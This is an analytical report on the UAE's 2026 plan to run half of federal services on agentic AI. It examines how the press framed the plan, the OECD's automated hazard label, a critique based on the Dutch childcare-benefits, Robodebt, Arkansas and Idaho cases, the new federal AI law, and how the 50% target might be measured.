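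Punjab Kesari's rewrite made one claim sound firmer. Knutsson had attributed the remark about "little room for error" to unnamed critics, but Punjab Kesari dropped the attribution and stated as fact that the "aggressive timeline leaves little room for error".

All three texts come from one columnist, who named no critics, so they are one piece of evidence about how people abroad saw the plan. A reader counting reactions could easily mistake them for the concerns of three outlets that had each looked into the plan.

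### How other outlets described the plan

Business Today had used the phrase ten days before Fox News, in its headline "World's first AI-run government?" The Indian magazine's article mostly summarized the announcement, with some history of the UAE's digital services, and included no critics. Its description of the country as "positioning itself at the forefront of autonomous governance" reads more like admiration than alarm, so "AI-run" was not always meant as a criticism.

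The Belarusian opposition news site Charter 97 ran the most exaggerated headline, *UAE Head Announces Handing Over The Country's Governance To AI* (2026), which suggested that the country's rulers were giving up power. The article itself was much closer to the announcement, describing a plan to move "up to 50%" of government services and operations to autonomous AI within two years. The only outside reaction it included was praise from Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging company Telegram, who called the decision "amazing".

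The technology site The Decoder was more critical. Its article *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* kept the word "half" in the headline and stated its warning directly instead of attributing it to unnamed critics. It said that autonomous AI systems still make errors and can amplify biases in their training data. It also warned of weak oversight, because the UAE has no democratic checks and restricts its press.

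The last point makes this objection stronger than Knutsson's because it is specific to the UAE. AI systems make errors everywhere, but errors are likely to last longer where journalists and elected representatives have less power to expose them. However, The Decoder made the objection in a single sentence and gave no example of a UAE government system that had gone wrong. Its only listed source was the post on X, which is shorter than the official statement and leaves out the phased rollout.

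Tyler Cowen, an American economist, reproduced the same post on his blog, Marginal Revolution, and added one line saying that announcements of this kind usually contain some publicity, but "I do not think this one is only PR". He gave no reasons there and didn't say whether the plan was wise or likely to work. The government has since launched agents, signed up technology companies and issued a law on how federal bodies may use AI, which supports his view that the plan was more than publicity.

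Computer Weekly was more careful than most, describing a shift from digital government to "what could become autonomous government". This wording leaves open whether the UAE will miss its target or choose to keep officials in charge of more decisions.

### The OECD monitor's "AI hazard" label

AI models produce the OECD monitor's labels, including the hazard label on its entry about the UAE's plan. The entry carries a notice that its contents should not be reported as the official views of the OECD or its member countries, so the label does not mean that the OECD has declared the plan a hazard. The entry still looks more official than any newspaper headline, because the OECD advises governments on AI policy.

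OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how the system works:

1. A news-tracking service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.
2. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, reads summaries of the events that involve AI and filters out those that seem irrelevant.
3. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the remaining events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
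4. The models classify each news article separately. If the articles get different labels, the event takes the most common one.
5. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and other details, using up to three of the articles.

The OECD does not describe any step in which a person checks individual labels, and it says it does not independently verify the information in the monitor.

The two main labels are "AI incident," for an event in which an AI system has directly or indirectly caused harm, and "AI hazard," for an event that "could plausibly lead" to harm. Such harm includes injuries, violations of people's rights and disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition of a hazard sets no minimum probability, so the label doesn't show how likely harm is or whether this plan is more dangerous than another government's.

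The monitor applies the label selectively. The OECD says it analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day and identifies around ten incidents or hazards, although the same page elsewhere gives an average of 30. Even so, a plan to let AI make decisions in half of a government would almost always count as a hazard under this definition, however well designed.

The entry on the UAE lists five articles, all dated 23 April. The model's explanation is nearly the same for each: the systems will be autonomous and widely used, so they could plausibly cause harm, but nobody has reported any yet. One of the five is Cowen's blog post, which consists almost entirely of Sheikh Mohammed's words. Another, from the cryptocurrency news site BeInCrypto, has the headline "Dubai Will be Run By AI Agents, Says UAE Government", which confuses one emirate with the federal government.

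The models were therefore responding mainly to the government's own description of its plan. The OECD entry is a reasonable reminder that AI decisions could lead to "mismanagement, rights violations, or operational disruptions", but it contains no separate evidence about the UAE's systems. It also doesn't cover the four agents, because the monitor adds articles to an event for only about four days and the launch came almost a month later.

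### Where the phrase came from

Much of the language in these headlines came from the UAE government. Sheikh Mohammed wrote in his post that half of government "will run on Agentic AI" and operate "through autonomous systems". Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* described a move "towards autonomous, intelligence driven government systems".

Officials also kept using the April statement's phrase "autonomous execution and decision-making", which Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026) repeated on 12 May, eight days before the launch. At the launch, Omar Sultan Al Olama, the minister of state for artificial intelligence, said the technology was enabling systems capable of "independent thinking, planning, and execution", according to the Dubai Media Office. On the same day, however, the government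 described a customer service agent that helps employees find information.

Publications in the region were no more consistent than those abroad. The Khaleej Times, a Dubai newspaper, ran the headline *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services*, as listed by the news aggregator GCC AI Research. The National's headline, which said the agents would "aid" tax audits and customer service, was closer to the official descriptions. Nine days later, however, a feature in The National said the goal was for half of government services to be "provided by AI". Emirates 24/7's *UAE launches AI assistants for government services, says Mohammed bin Rashid* (2026) called the four systems "assistants", which suggests much less independence than "agents".

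The business publication MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reversed its wording within days. Its article *UAE Rolls Out 4 AI Agents to Speed Procurement, Audits, and Support* referred to "government-run artificial intelligence agents", but its roundup for the same week, *AI Dispatch*, said the UAE was among the first governments to attempt "an AI-run operation of this scale".

| Wording | Used by | What it described |
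|---|---|---|
| "will run on Agentic AI" | Sheikh Mohammed, 23 April | Half of government sectors, services and operations |
| "AI-run government?" | Business Today, 23 April | The government |
| "The Country's Governance" handed to AI | Charter 97, 24 April | The whole country |
| "run by autonomous AI agents" | The Decoder, after the April announcement | Half of the government |
| "AI-run government" | Fox News, about 3 May | The government |
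| "to run public services" | Khaleej Times, at the launch | The four agents |
| "AI assistants" | Emirates 24/7, 20 May | The four agents |

The headline writers made changes of their own. Fox News and Business Today left out "half" when they wrote "AI-run government", and Charter 97 turned a plan for services and operations into one for governing the country. The smaller change from "run on" to "run by" or "AI-run" also matters. Sheikh Mohammed's phrase could mean that the government would rely on agents the way a hospital relies on electricity and computer systems, with its managers still in charge, while "AI-run" suggests that the agents would be in charge. He encouraged the second reading, though, by adding in the same post that AI "decides" and "executes".

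The word "decides" caused some of the confusion. In descriptions of AI agents, it often means choosing the next step in a task, such as which database to search, while in government a decision usually means a ruling on someone's case, such as refusing a permit. UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026) used the technical meaning when it described agentic AI as able to "decide the steps needed" to reach a goal, which an agent could do without ruling on an application. But the official phrase "autonomous execution and decision-making" was not limited to choosing steps, so journalists had good reason to think it included decisions about people.

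### Whether "AI-run" is accurate

"AI-run" is the wrong description for the first four agents, which mostly assist staff. Some reports of the launch missed this even though they repeated the official descriptions. MENA Startup Digest's *UAE Deploys First AI Agents to Automate Key Government Services* said the agents were designed to handle complex tasks "without direct human intervention". A few lines later, it explained that the customer service agent gives government staff quick access to information. An employee who uses that information to answer a customer is still involved in the task.

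The Fox News column came out before the agents did, and its headline was about what the UAE planned to do within two years, so it would be unfair to judge the headline only by the launch. Four modest agents in the first month can't show what the government will look like in 2028. A better test is whether officials intend to let AI systems make decisions by themselves, and the evidence on that has changed since May.

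By August, officials were putting more emphasis on human control. The Indian news agency ANI reported in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) that more than 100 of them attended a workshop on 9 August on using agents for strategy and policy, under the principle "human leads, AI enables". A week later, The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026) described to Indian readers almost the opposite of "AI-run government". It said the UAE's model "does not envisage simply handing government decision-making to machines", because officials would set priorities and exercise judgement over "consequential matters".

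The Week's account was closer to what the first four agents do than the Fox News headline was, but it may have been too generous. The Week mentioned only a framework that divided responsibilities among ministries. It did not cite a rule that kept consequential decisions with officials, or say which decisions counted as consequential. The August workshop also concerned more sensitive work than the first agents handle. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* said that extending agents into executive decision-making "may well test" the principle that humans lead.

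Al Amir (2026) reported on 8 December, in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, that the Cabinet had issued a decree-law on AI that applies to all federal bodies. Under the law, AI systems cannot replace a federal body, and using one does not transfer the body's legal powers to it. AI systems can analyse information and recommend what an official should do, but they may not exercise discretionary powers, which let an official choose between several lawful outcomes, for example when deciding whether to waive a fine.

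If federal bodies follow the law, the UAE will not literally have an AI-run government. Charter 97's headline is the least accurate, since the law specifically prohibits handing a public body's powers to AI.

However, the law does not rule out every autonomous decision. Al Amir reported that it lets federal bodies use AI in "making decisions" without first amending the laws that govern their work. The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) summarised the law as requiring human review of AI-generated decisions, recommendations and procedures. In Al Amir's more detailed account, oversight must be proportionate to the risks and the system's autonomy. That could mean an official approves every case in a high-risk service but checks only a sample in a low-risk one.

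Many routine services involve little or no discretion. If the rules say that anyone with a valid lease and no unpaid fines can renew a licence, an agent could check both conditions and issue the renewal without judging the applicant. The law as Al Amir described it seems to allow this. The Cabinet has yet to issue general regulations on how federal bodies use AI, and it may add rules for particular bodies or sectors. If those rules let agents complete routine cases alone, The Decoder's headline about half the government could prove roughly right for some federal services, though officials would still run the ministries that provide them.

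## The argument that the plan is reckless

Gabriela Ramos and Emilija Stojmenova Duh made the fullest early case against the UAE's plan, which they called "reckless", in an essay that the Taipei Times carried in May. They wrote it for Project Syndicate, which supplies commentary to newspapers around the world. Ramos oversaw the development of UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI and was once chief of staff at the OECD. Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, is an associate professor of electrical engineering. The essay's main evidence is that older government systems wrongly took money or care from people in the Netherlands, Australia and the American states of Arkansas and Idaho.

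All four cases are real, and the harm was severe. But only the Dutch system would usually count as AI, and Ramos and Stojmenova Duh get several details wrong. The cases also support some parts of their argument much better than others.

### The steps of the argument

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh begin with past cases in which governments handed decisions to algorithms and people lost money, homes and care. Each of those failures involved one system in one agency, while the UAE plans to use agents across half of its federal government.

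They then argue that agents would make the old problems worse. A caseworker's mistake hurts one person, but an agent's can affect thousands before anyone notices. An agent also makes a chain of decisions, each based on the last, so by the time the harm is visible it is too late to trace the cause. Finally, they object that people have to prove the system wrong, when the state ought to justify what it did. That burden is heaviest for people with little time, money, legal help or command of the language.

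Critics also think the way the UAE will judge its ministries rewards speed over care. They expect other governments to feel pressure to follow, which would spread the harm beyond the UAE.

To show what could go wrong, they imagine three people:

- An AI agent flags a single mother's bank activity and her childcare benefits stop. Her appeal takes her from one automated system to another, with no person to talk to, just as the rent comes due.
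- A migrant worker cannot renew his residency because the system cannot read his employer's filings.
- An elderly widow's pension stops because two databases conflict, and she cannot make sense of the website or app.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that these are "documented patterns" rather than hypotheticals. That description fits the mother's case. In late 2020, Arkansas suddenly stopped paying unemployment benefits to thousands of people after it began using an algorithm to check identities. In *Unemployment Benefits ID Checks*, a lawyer who worked on the cases recalls that clients proved who they were several times and still did not get their money.

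The evidence for the other two is less direct. Amnesty International Australia's *Amnesty report finds automated risk profiling systems breach human rights* lists France's residence permit system among those that have used risk profiling, but risk profiling is a different problem from an unreadable filing. The widow's case resembles Australia's Robodebt scheme, which also relied on a mismatch between two sets of figures, though Robodebt created debts rather than stopping pensions.

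The two authors do not oppose digital government. They think the UAE has the money, talent and stability to build a system that helps officials decide instead of replacing them. The first four agents, as the government has described them, mostly help officials in this way, so the dispute is about what comes next.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that a self-learning system wrongly accused about 35,000 Dutch families of fraud "in 2021", but that was the year the Dutch cabinet fell over the affair. The tax authority adopted the system in 2013, and the scandal became public in 2018, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on parliamentary documents and an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority.

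The tax authority pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and works out the exact amount later. Its "risk classification model" scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. The model could change its scoring as it processed more cases, without a programmer rewriting it. One factor was Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher scores. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh instead name dual nationality and foreign-sounding names as the risk factors. Dual nationality is a different criterion, because a dual national can be a Dutch citizen.

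When the score was high, the tax authority suspended the family's payments at once and sent the file to an official, who could not see what had produced the score. The official could label the parent a fraudster over a minor error. A missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the authority to reclaim everything it had paid, which could easily be tens of thousands of euros. If a parent labelled a fraudster had to repay more than €3,000, the authority assumed serious fault without checking and refused to let them pay in instalments.

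Amnesty International reported that nobody knew exactly how many people the affair had harmed. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 each in compensation. The essay's figure of 35,000 families is plausible given those numbers, but the Taipei Times text gives no source for it or for the claim that the state took more than 2,000 children into care.

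Four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. It still took until December 2020 for a parliamentary committee to conclude that the injustice was unprecedented, and the cabinet fell the following month.

The Dutch case is the essay's best example, because the system did use AI and it discriminated. But Amnesty International describes the model as a small, though important, part of the scandal. The model helped choose which families to investigate, while the harsh repayment rules and the officials who applied them caused much of the harm. Shorter accounts often leave the officials out. In *Governments are rushing to embrace AI. They should think twice*, Bhardwaj uses the Dutch case to make an argument similar to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh's, but writes that the risk scores fed into "automated operations"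 that ordered repayments.

### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt was a scheme to recover money that the Australian government believed it had overpaid to people on benefits. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* explains that the scheme spread many recipients' yearly income evenly across the financial year. It then compared that average with the income they had reported while receiving payments, and based the debt on the difference.

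Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work, studies and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount each fortnight while claiming. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* notes that students were especially exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year don't match.

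This calculation used no AI. A clerk with a calculator would have made the same error, but much more slowly. In the lead-up to Christmas 2016, the government was sending more than 20,000 automated notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal. Robodebt is therefore strong evidence for Ramos and Stojmenova Duh's point about scale, and it suggests that the danger comes from automation in general.

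Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that Robodebt pursued 433,000 people for A$1.7 billion. This matches Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, which reported A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. They accurately quote the Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, as calling Robodebt "neither fair nor legal"; the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* reproduces the passage. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh also recall mothers who testified that their sons killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

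The scheme ended in November 2019, when it faced a challenge in the Federal Court. In August 2022 the government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. More capable software would not have fixed this, because the computers were following officials' instructions. An AI agent given the same unlawful rule might detect the problem, or it might apply the rule faster.

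### Home care in Arkansas

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that Arkansas and Idaho "replaced nurses with algorithms" to assess home care. In Arkansas, nurses kept visiting patients but stopped deciding how many hours of care each one got, according to *ARChoices*, a guide for patients from Legal Aid of Arkansas. Before 2013, a nurse asked about 30 questions and then chose the hours. From 2013, the nurse asked more than 280 questions but still chose the hours. From 2016, an algorithm used the answers to sort each patient into one of 23 groups, which determined the hours.

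The programme helped about 8,800 people with tasks such as dressing and bathing, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). About half of them lost hours of care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by one of the patients' lawyers. People with cerebral palsy, quadriplegia and multiple sclerosis lost 20% to 50% of their care. The lawyer's account gives these conditions and this range for Arkansas alone, whereas the essay gives them for Arkansas and Idaho together. Patients who sued the state described going without food, sitting in soiled clothing and missing treatments, according to Midpage's summary of the case (2017).

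The algorithm was a fixed set of sorting rules, with no learning involved. It was also better understood than Ramos and Stojmenova Duh suggest when they write that "not even its creators" could fully explain it. Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, who invented the algorithms, understood them well enough to find a fault in the state's software. It had put a patient named Ethel Jacobs in a less severe category than it should have, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016). The patients' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, did accuse state officials of not understanding the algorithm, in Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven individuals with disabilities continue the legal fight* (2017).

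The essay also claims that a federal court called the algorithm "wildly irrational". Those words appear in the headline of a Guardian article, which Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Medicaid work requirements case* lists among its press coverage. The written federal rulings were narrower. In July 2016 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), declined to stop the state from using its assessment tool. In November the same court, in *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), ruled for Jacobs because of how the state had notified her of the cut, but for the state on another of her claims. The judge gave his reasons aloud in court, so he may have criticised the algorithm there, but the written judgment does not support the quotation.

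A state court went further in May 2018, again on procedural grounds. It barred Arkansas from using the algorithm to set hours until the state had properly adopted a rule allowing it, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the state then passed an emergency rule and kept using the algorithm, and that the Arkansas Supreme Court accepted this as compliance. A different system replaced the algorithm in 2019. De Liban told The Markup (2020) that the new system removed about 30% of the people who had previously qualified for the programme.

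### Home care in Idaho

Idaho's system fits the essay's argument about opacity better, though it was the simpler of the two. The state used software to set a yearly limit on care spending for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor visited each person and entered their needs on a form, and the software added or subtracted money for each answer. One woman's budget began at about $24,477. The software subtracted $3,191 for her age, added $8,882 for her living situation, and made further adjustments to reach a total.

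People's budgets began to fall sharply around 2011, by as much as 42% according to The Markup. When the families' lawyer asked how the state had calculated the new amounts, officials refused to tell him and called the method a trade secret. Eppink (2023) recalled in *AI in Government*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, that a court order then forced the state to hand over formulas in "a fairly basic Microsoft Excel spreadsheet". State employees testified about the formulas, but none could explain why some budgets had dropped so far, and each pointed to a colleague who might know.

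In March 2016 the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho ruled in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the tool was so unreliable that it "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights". The state had built the tool from 733 of 3,512 records because so many of the others contained errors or gaps. Officials estimated that it would give 10% to 15% of people too little money, but they had never checked how many it had actually underfunded. In an earlier period, staff raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered by hand, though they did not review every budget, so the share of all budgets that were wrong may have been different.

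The court ordered the state to improve the tool and test it regularly, but did not ban it. The state also had to make sure that everyone had a suitable person to help them appeal. An earlier injunction had restored the plaintiffs' old budgets. Courthouse News reported that a later settlement would keep existing budgets in place while the state built a replacement for the tool. Eppink told the Senate in 2023 that the two sides were still in court over the new system.

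Similar disputes continue elsewhere. In May, the same month the essay appeared in Taipei, Legal Aid of Nebraska announced a lawsuit over that state's disability assessments (*Nebraskan with disabilities backed by four nonprofits sues state*, 2026).

| System | Did it use AI? | What officials or assessors still did | What forced a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch risk classification model | Yes, a self-learning model | Reviewed flagged files and labelled parents as fraudsters | Public scandal and a parliamentary inquiry |
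| Robodebt | No, it averaged income | Chose the formula, then sent automated notices | Legal challenge |
| Arkansas home care | No, it used fixed sorting rules | Nurses asked the questions but could not set the hours | State court ruling on public notice |
| Idaho home care | No, it used spreadsheet formulas | Assessors entered the answers; staff could raise a budget on review | Federal court ruling and settlement |

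### How far the cases apply to the UAE

None of the four systems was an AI agent, so their records can't show how often an agent would make mistakes. They also made kinds of decisions that the UAE's first four agents, as described, do not make. For example, a customer service agent that finds information for an employee cannot cut anyone's care. If the federal government stopped after these four agents, the comparison with Robodebt would be far-fetched.

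The Dutch case is harder to dismiss, because officials reviewed the flagged files there too. The UAE's tax auditing agent is meant to help staff verify data and review tax cases, which is close to what the Dutch model did. The government has not explained whether its agent ranks taxpayers by risk. If it does, auditors will need to see the reasons for a ranking, and the tax authority should not act against a taxpayer until they have checked it. The UAE has no personal income tax, so a mistake would mostly hurt businesses, but a small company can run out of money while it disputes a bill.

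Phase One brings the plan closer to the essay's three imagined cases because it includes services for residents. The case most relevant to the UAE is the migrant worker, whose residency renewal may be among those services. The federal authority responsible for residency already uses AI to speed up visa applications, residency permits and work authorisations, according to Gulf News' *Agentic AI*. If wrongly refused, a foreign worker could lose both his job and his right to stay. He would also find it hard to contest the refusal if he needed his employer's help or did not read Arabic or English well.

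The essay's three risks depend on AI in different ways. Scale is a risk with any automated system, and how quickly officials can find and reverse a mistake matters more as the UAE moves more services to agents.

Idaho's formulas were opaque even though they were simple, because the state kept them secret and its own staff did not understand them. An AI agent is much more complicated than a spreadsheet, so Ramos and Stojmenova Duh have good reason to expect its decisions to be harder to explain. But they go too far in writing that the trail is "effectively lost", because a government can require an agent to record every document it opens and every step it takes. Such a log would show, for example, that the agent read the wrong filing, though it might not show why the agent gave one piece of evidence more weight than another.

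Whether the government or the citizen bears the burden of proof depends mostly on rules the government writes for itself. Dutch families lost their payments as soon as the model flagged them and then had to prove they were entitled to the money, often without knowing what was missing from their files. The injunction in Idaho kept people's budgets in place until the state had properly explained the cuts. The UAE could adopt the same rule for its agents, so that a benefit or permit stays valid until an official has given reasons for ending it. The law on AI in federal bodies that followed the essay requires human oversight, but oversight alone would not settle who bears the burden of proof.

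### Speed as a measure

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that a government that evaluates its ministries "by speed of adoption and mastery of AI" is not tracking what matters. They leave out a third measure, "quality of implementation", which appears between those two in the announcement that Marginal Revolution reproduced. The omission makes the UAE's approach look more careless than it was. But a minister can't be sure that avoiding wrongful refusals will count for as much as meeting the deadline, because there is no published method for scoring quality.

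The Dutch affair contains better evidence for their criticism than anything they cite. The tax authority had to show that its new methods of detecting fraud recovered enough money from the people it accused to cover their cost. Amnesty International argued that this gave the authority a reason to take as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were true.

A speed target could have a similar but milder effect by discouraging ministries from pausing a faulty agent. The simplest remedy would be to publish wrongful decisions and how long they took to correct alongside the adoption figures, and to judge ministers on both.

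### Whether agents could make fewer mistakes than officials

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh compare automated systems with a fair and attentive caseworker, but real officials get tired, apply rules differently from one another and sometimes favour people they know. A well-tested agent with proper human review could treat applicants more consistently and make fewer mistakes. If so, delaying it would also harm people, although news stories about algorithms would not name them.

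Arkansas made this argument for its own system. It said the old method, which gave nurses wide freedom to set hours, invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions, according to the University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. The federal government agreed at least in part. It approved the new programme on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool, and later told the state it could not return to nurses' discretion, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. Fries, the algorithm's inventor, also defended it as a research-based way to share out limited care.

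But Arkansas could not prove its point. Patients said there was little evidence that nurses had been biased. Officials said many people had gained hours under the algorithm, but patients said the state had failed to produce figures on how many had gained or lost. Fries himself thought the state had introduced the system badly. He said officials had ignored his advice to protect existing patients or change their care gradually, and to let people adjust the algorithm's results.

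To make its case convincingly, the UAE would need to compare its agents with its officials on the same cases. A ministry could take several thousand closed applications for residency renewal, remove the outcomes, and have both the agent and a group of officials decide them again. Experienced reviewers could then judge which decisions were right, without knowing which came from the agent.

The results would have to report wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately, since a system can avoid wrongful refusals by approving everyone. They would also have to cover different nationalities, languages and types of job. Idaho defended its tool by pointing out that the average person spent less than their budget, and the court replied that this did not help the hundreds of people whose budgets were too small.

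The ministry should also test its human reviewers by adding files with known mistakes and counting how many they catch. Human review alone is not enough, since Dutch officials looked at the flagged files and still accused innocent parents. Once agents are in use, the ministry would need to recheck a random sample of refusals, because complaint figures will miss the people least able to appeal.

The government has not published error rates for its first four agents or for the officials they assist. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh doubt that the UAE can deal with the risks within two years, but they don't estimate how long it would take. A ministry could run a trial on closed applications before the deadline without putting any resident's permit at risk.

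## Whether half of government can be moved to agents by 2028

Technology analysts were less excited about the UAE's plan than its ministers were, and less alarmed than Ramos and Stojmenova Duh. They looked mainly at whether the country could move half of government to agents in two years. The answer depends largely on what the government counts as moved, and it has not published a definition. By early December 2026 it had collected project proposals, approved a shared technical system and announced an assistant for the public, but it had not reported how many services it had moved.

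### What the analysts expected

Soon after the April announcement, Computer Weekly interviewed Mohamed Roushdy of Reem Finance and Manish Ranjan, who researches software and cloud computing at the market research firm IDC.

Ranjan thought the UAE already had most of the computing capacity needed to run agents on a large scale, which he said few governments could claim. He expected the hardest part to be redesigning workflows, policies and processes. In a federal government, he said, that is "a multi-year change management exercise rather than a technology roll-out".

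Suppose a ministry's rules require applicants to bring an original certificate to a counter, where an employee stamps it. An agent can't complete that step, however good its AI model is. Someone has to change the rule to accept an electronic record, persuade the body that issues the certificates to share its data, and decide what happens when the record and the certificate disagree, and buying more computers would not speed up any of that work.

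Ranjan didn't predict that the UAE would miss its deadline, and two years is a "multi-year" period. But if he is right, the number of procedures ministries have rewritten is a better sign of progress than the number of agents they have bought.

Roushdy said the UAE could reach 50% "if defined as AI-assisted or AI-enabled services", especially where a service handles many simple cases. He thought problems of trust, governance and accountability would still limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

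Roushdy also expected three practical problems to slow the work: old computer systems that don't connect, data of uneven quality, and limited "sovereign" computing capacity, meaning computers under the country's own control. The last problem doesn't necessarily contradict Ranjan, who was describing the country's total capacity, including commercial cloud services, while Roushdy was most concerned about sensitive work. A government may have plenty of computing power available and still not want to process residents' medical records on most of it.

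Roushdy's concern became more relevant in November, when the Cabinet approved a strategy that aims to run at least 90% of agentic models and systems within secure government infrastructure, according to the official account in Gulf News. Ministries will therefore have limited room to use outside capacity if the government's own runs short.

### Cutting procedures before automating them

In July, a consultancy advised Gulf governments to simplify their work before adding AI. Oliver Wyman's *The right time to deploy AI is after cutting bureaucracy* separates the unavoidable difficulty of governing, such as reforming health care, from the complexity that institutions create for themselves through duplicate reports and excessive approvals. It recommends this order:

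1. Remove unnecessary approvals and reports, and make clear who can decide what.
2. Redesign work so that people spend their time on tasks that need human judgement.
3. Use AI on the most serious bottlenecks that remain.

The consultancy reasons that AI tends to amplify whatever is already there. For example, a permit might need four approvals, two of which check the same thing. An agent could collect all four quickly, and the ministry could report a faster service even though one check was still redundant. If the ministry removed the duplicate check first, the applicant would benefit even without an agent, and an agent added later would have fewer steps to get wrong.

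Oliver Wyman's advice to simplify procedures before automating them is sensible but untested. The firm sells advice on this kind of reorganisation, and its article does not compare governments that simplified first with governments that automated first. A ministry that followed the advice strictly and spent a year simplifying its procedures would have only a year left to build agents. Building an agent can also expose duplicate steps, because staff have to write down exactly what happens to each application. A ministry could therefore simplify and automate one service at a time instead of reorganising everything first.

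The UAE's approach is closer to this combined one. At the meeting where it announced the 50% target, the Cabinet also adopted a code for "Government Services and Zero Bureaucracy", which sets common standards for simplifying procedures, according to the Dubai Media Office.

In June, officials discussed how to choose which work to convert first. Sharjah 24's *UAE advances government AI transformation plan* (2026) lists their criteria, which included clear procedures, usable data, the number of transactions and the number of people who would benefit. These criteria favour the busy, simple services that Roushdy thought most suitable, and should discourage ministries from starting with their most complicated procedures.

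### How the definition changes the answer

A hypothetical example shows why Roushdy's condition matters. A government has 100 services that handle one million transactions a year, each a single request from a person or company, such as an application to renew a permit.

The government introduces agents in its 20 busiest services, which handle 700,000 transactions. In 15 of them, the agent checks the documents and an official approves every case. The other five handle 100,000 simple permit renewals a year. The agent renews a permit by itself if the applicant meets every condition. It does this in 80,000 cases and passes the other 20,000 to officials.

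The government could now report any of three results:

- **By service:** 20 of its 100 services use an agent, or 20%.
- **By transaction:** 700,000 of its one million transactions go through a service with an agent, or 70%.
- **By autonomous decision:** an agent decides 80,000 of the one million cases without an official approving them, or 8%.

This government has passed a 50% target if it counts transactions, but it is far short if it counts services or autonomous decisions.

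A government that cared only about the number of services could instead put agents in 60 rarely used services that handle 50,000 transactions in total, with officials still approving every case. It would meet the target as measured by number of services, although 95% of transactions would be unaffected.

| Invented example | Agents in the 20 busiest services | Agents in 60 rarely used services |
|---|---|---|
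| Share of services with an agent | 20% | 60% |
| Share of transactions handled by those services | 70% | 5% |
| Share of transactions an agent decides alone | 8% | 0% |

The UAE's June criteria favor the busiest services. That is probably better for the public, because more people would notice the difference sooner. But ministries that follow the criteria would progress more slowly if the government counts services rather than transactions.

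Abolishing services can also change the percentage. Suppose the government has agents in 40 of its 100 services and then abolishes 20 of the others because nobody needs them. The share with agents rises from 40% to 50%, even though the government has added no agents. That would be legitimate, since governments should abolish useless services, but outsiders would need the original list of services to understand why the percentage had risen.

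Internal operations, such as payroll and building maintenance, add another difficulty because they don't handle applications from the public. If the same government had 400 internal operations and had moved 40% of them, along with 60% of its services, it would have moved 44% of the two combined. In his retreat speech, Al Gergawi set separate 50% goals for services and operations, so this government would have met its goal for services but missed its goal for operations.

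### What the government has defined

Officials have given at least six descriptions of what they are counting. For example, the August version in Aletihad's *UAE federal government officials attend agentic AI conversion workshop* (2026) included "tasks", while Sheikh Hamdan referred to "processes" in a November post quoted in Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Half of what? | Source |
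|---|---|---|
| 23 April | "sectors, services, and operations" | Dubai Media Office |
| 12 May | "processes and services" | Dubai Protocol |
| 18 May | "services and operations" | Dubai Media Office |
| 9 August | "operations, services and tasks" | Aletihad |
| 25 November | "operations, services and procedures" | Gulf News |
| 27 November | "sectors, services and processes" | Gokulan |

Some of these differences may come from translating Arabic into English, but a task is usually much smaller than a service. A single licence renewal can involve dozens of tasks.

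Officials have also changed how they describe the agents' role. In May, they said the models would make decisions independently. The November strategy instead refers to "models supported by Agentic AI", which could include services where officials make every decision. In the invented example, this change of wording raises the figure from 8% to 70%.

None of the six statements gives the number of federal services and operations in April 2026 or the share that already used agents. Federal human resources, for example, already had an agent. According to Sharjah 24, the mapping work that began in the spring covered "existing and in-development applications" as well as operations to convert. If the government counts these older systems toward the target, part of the target had already been met when the work began.

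In November 2025, Omar Sultan Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, said government entities had reached a 97% "utilisation rate" of AI tools, according to Al Jundi's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Index for Federal Entities launched*. If general use of AI tools counted towards the 50% target, the UAE would have met it before announcing it. The target must require more than that, but the government has not explained how much more.

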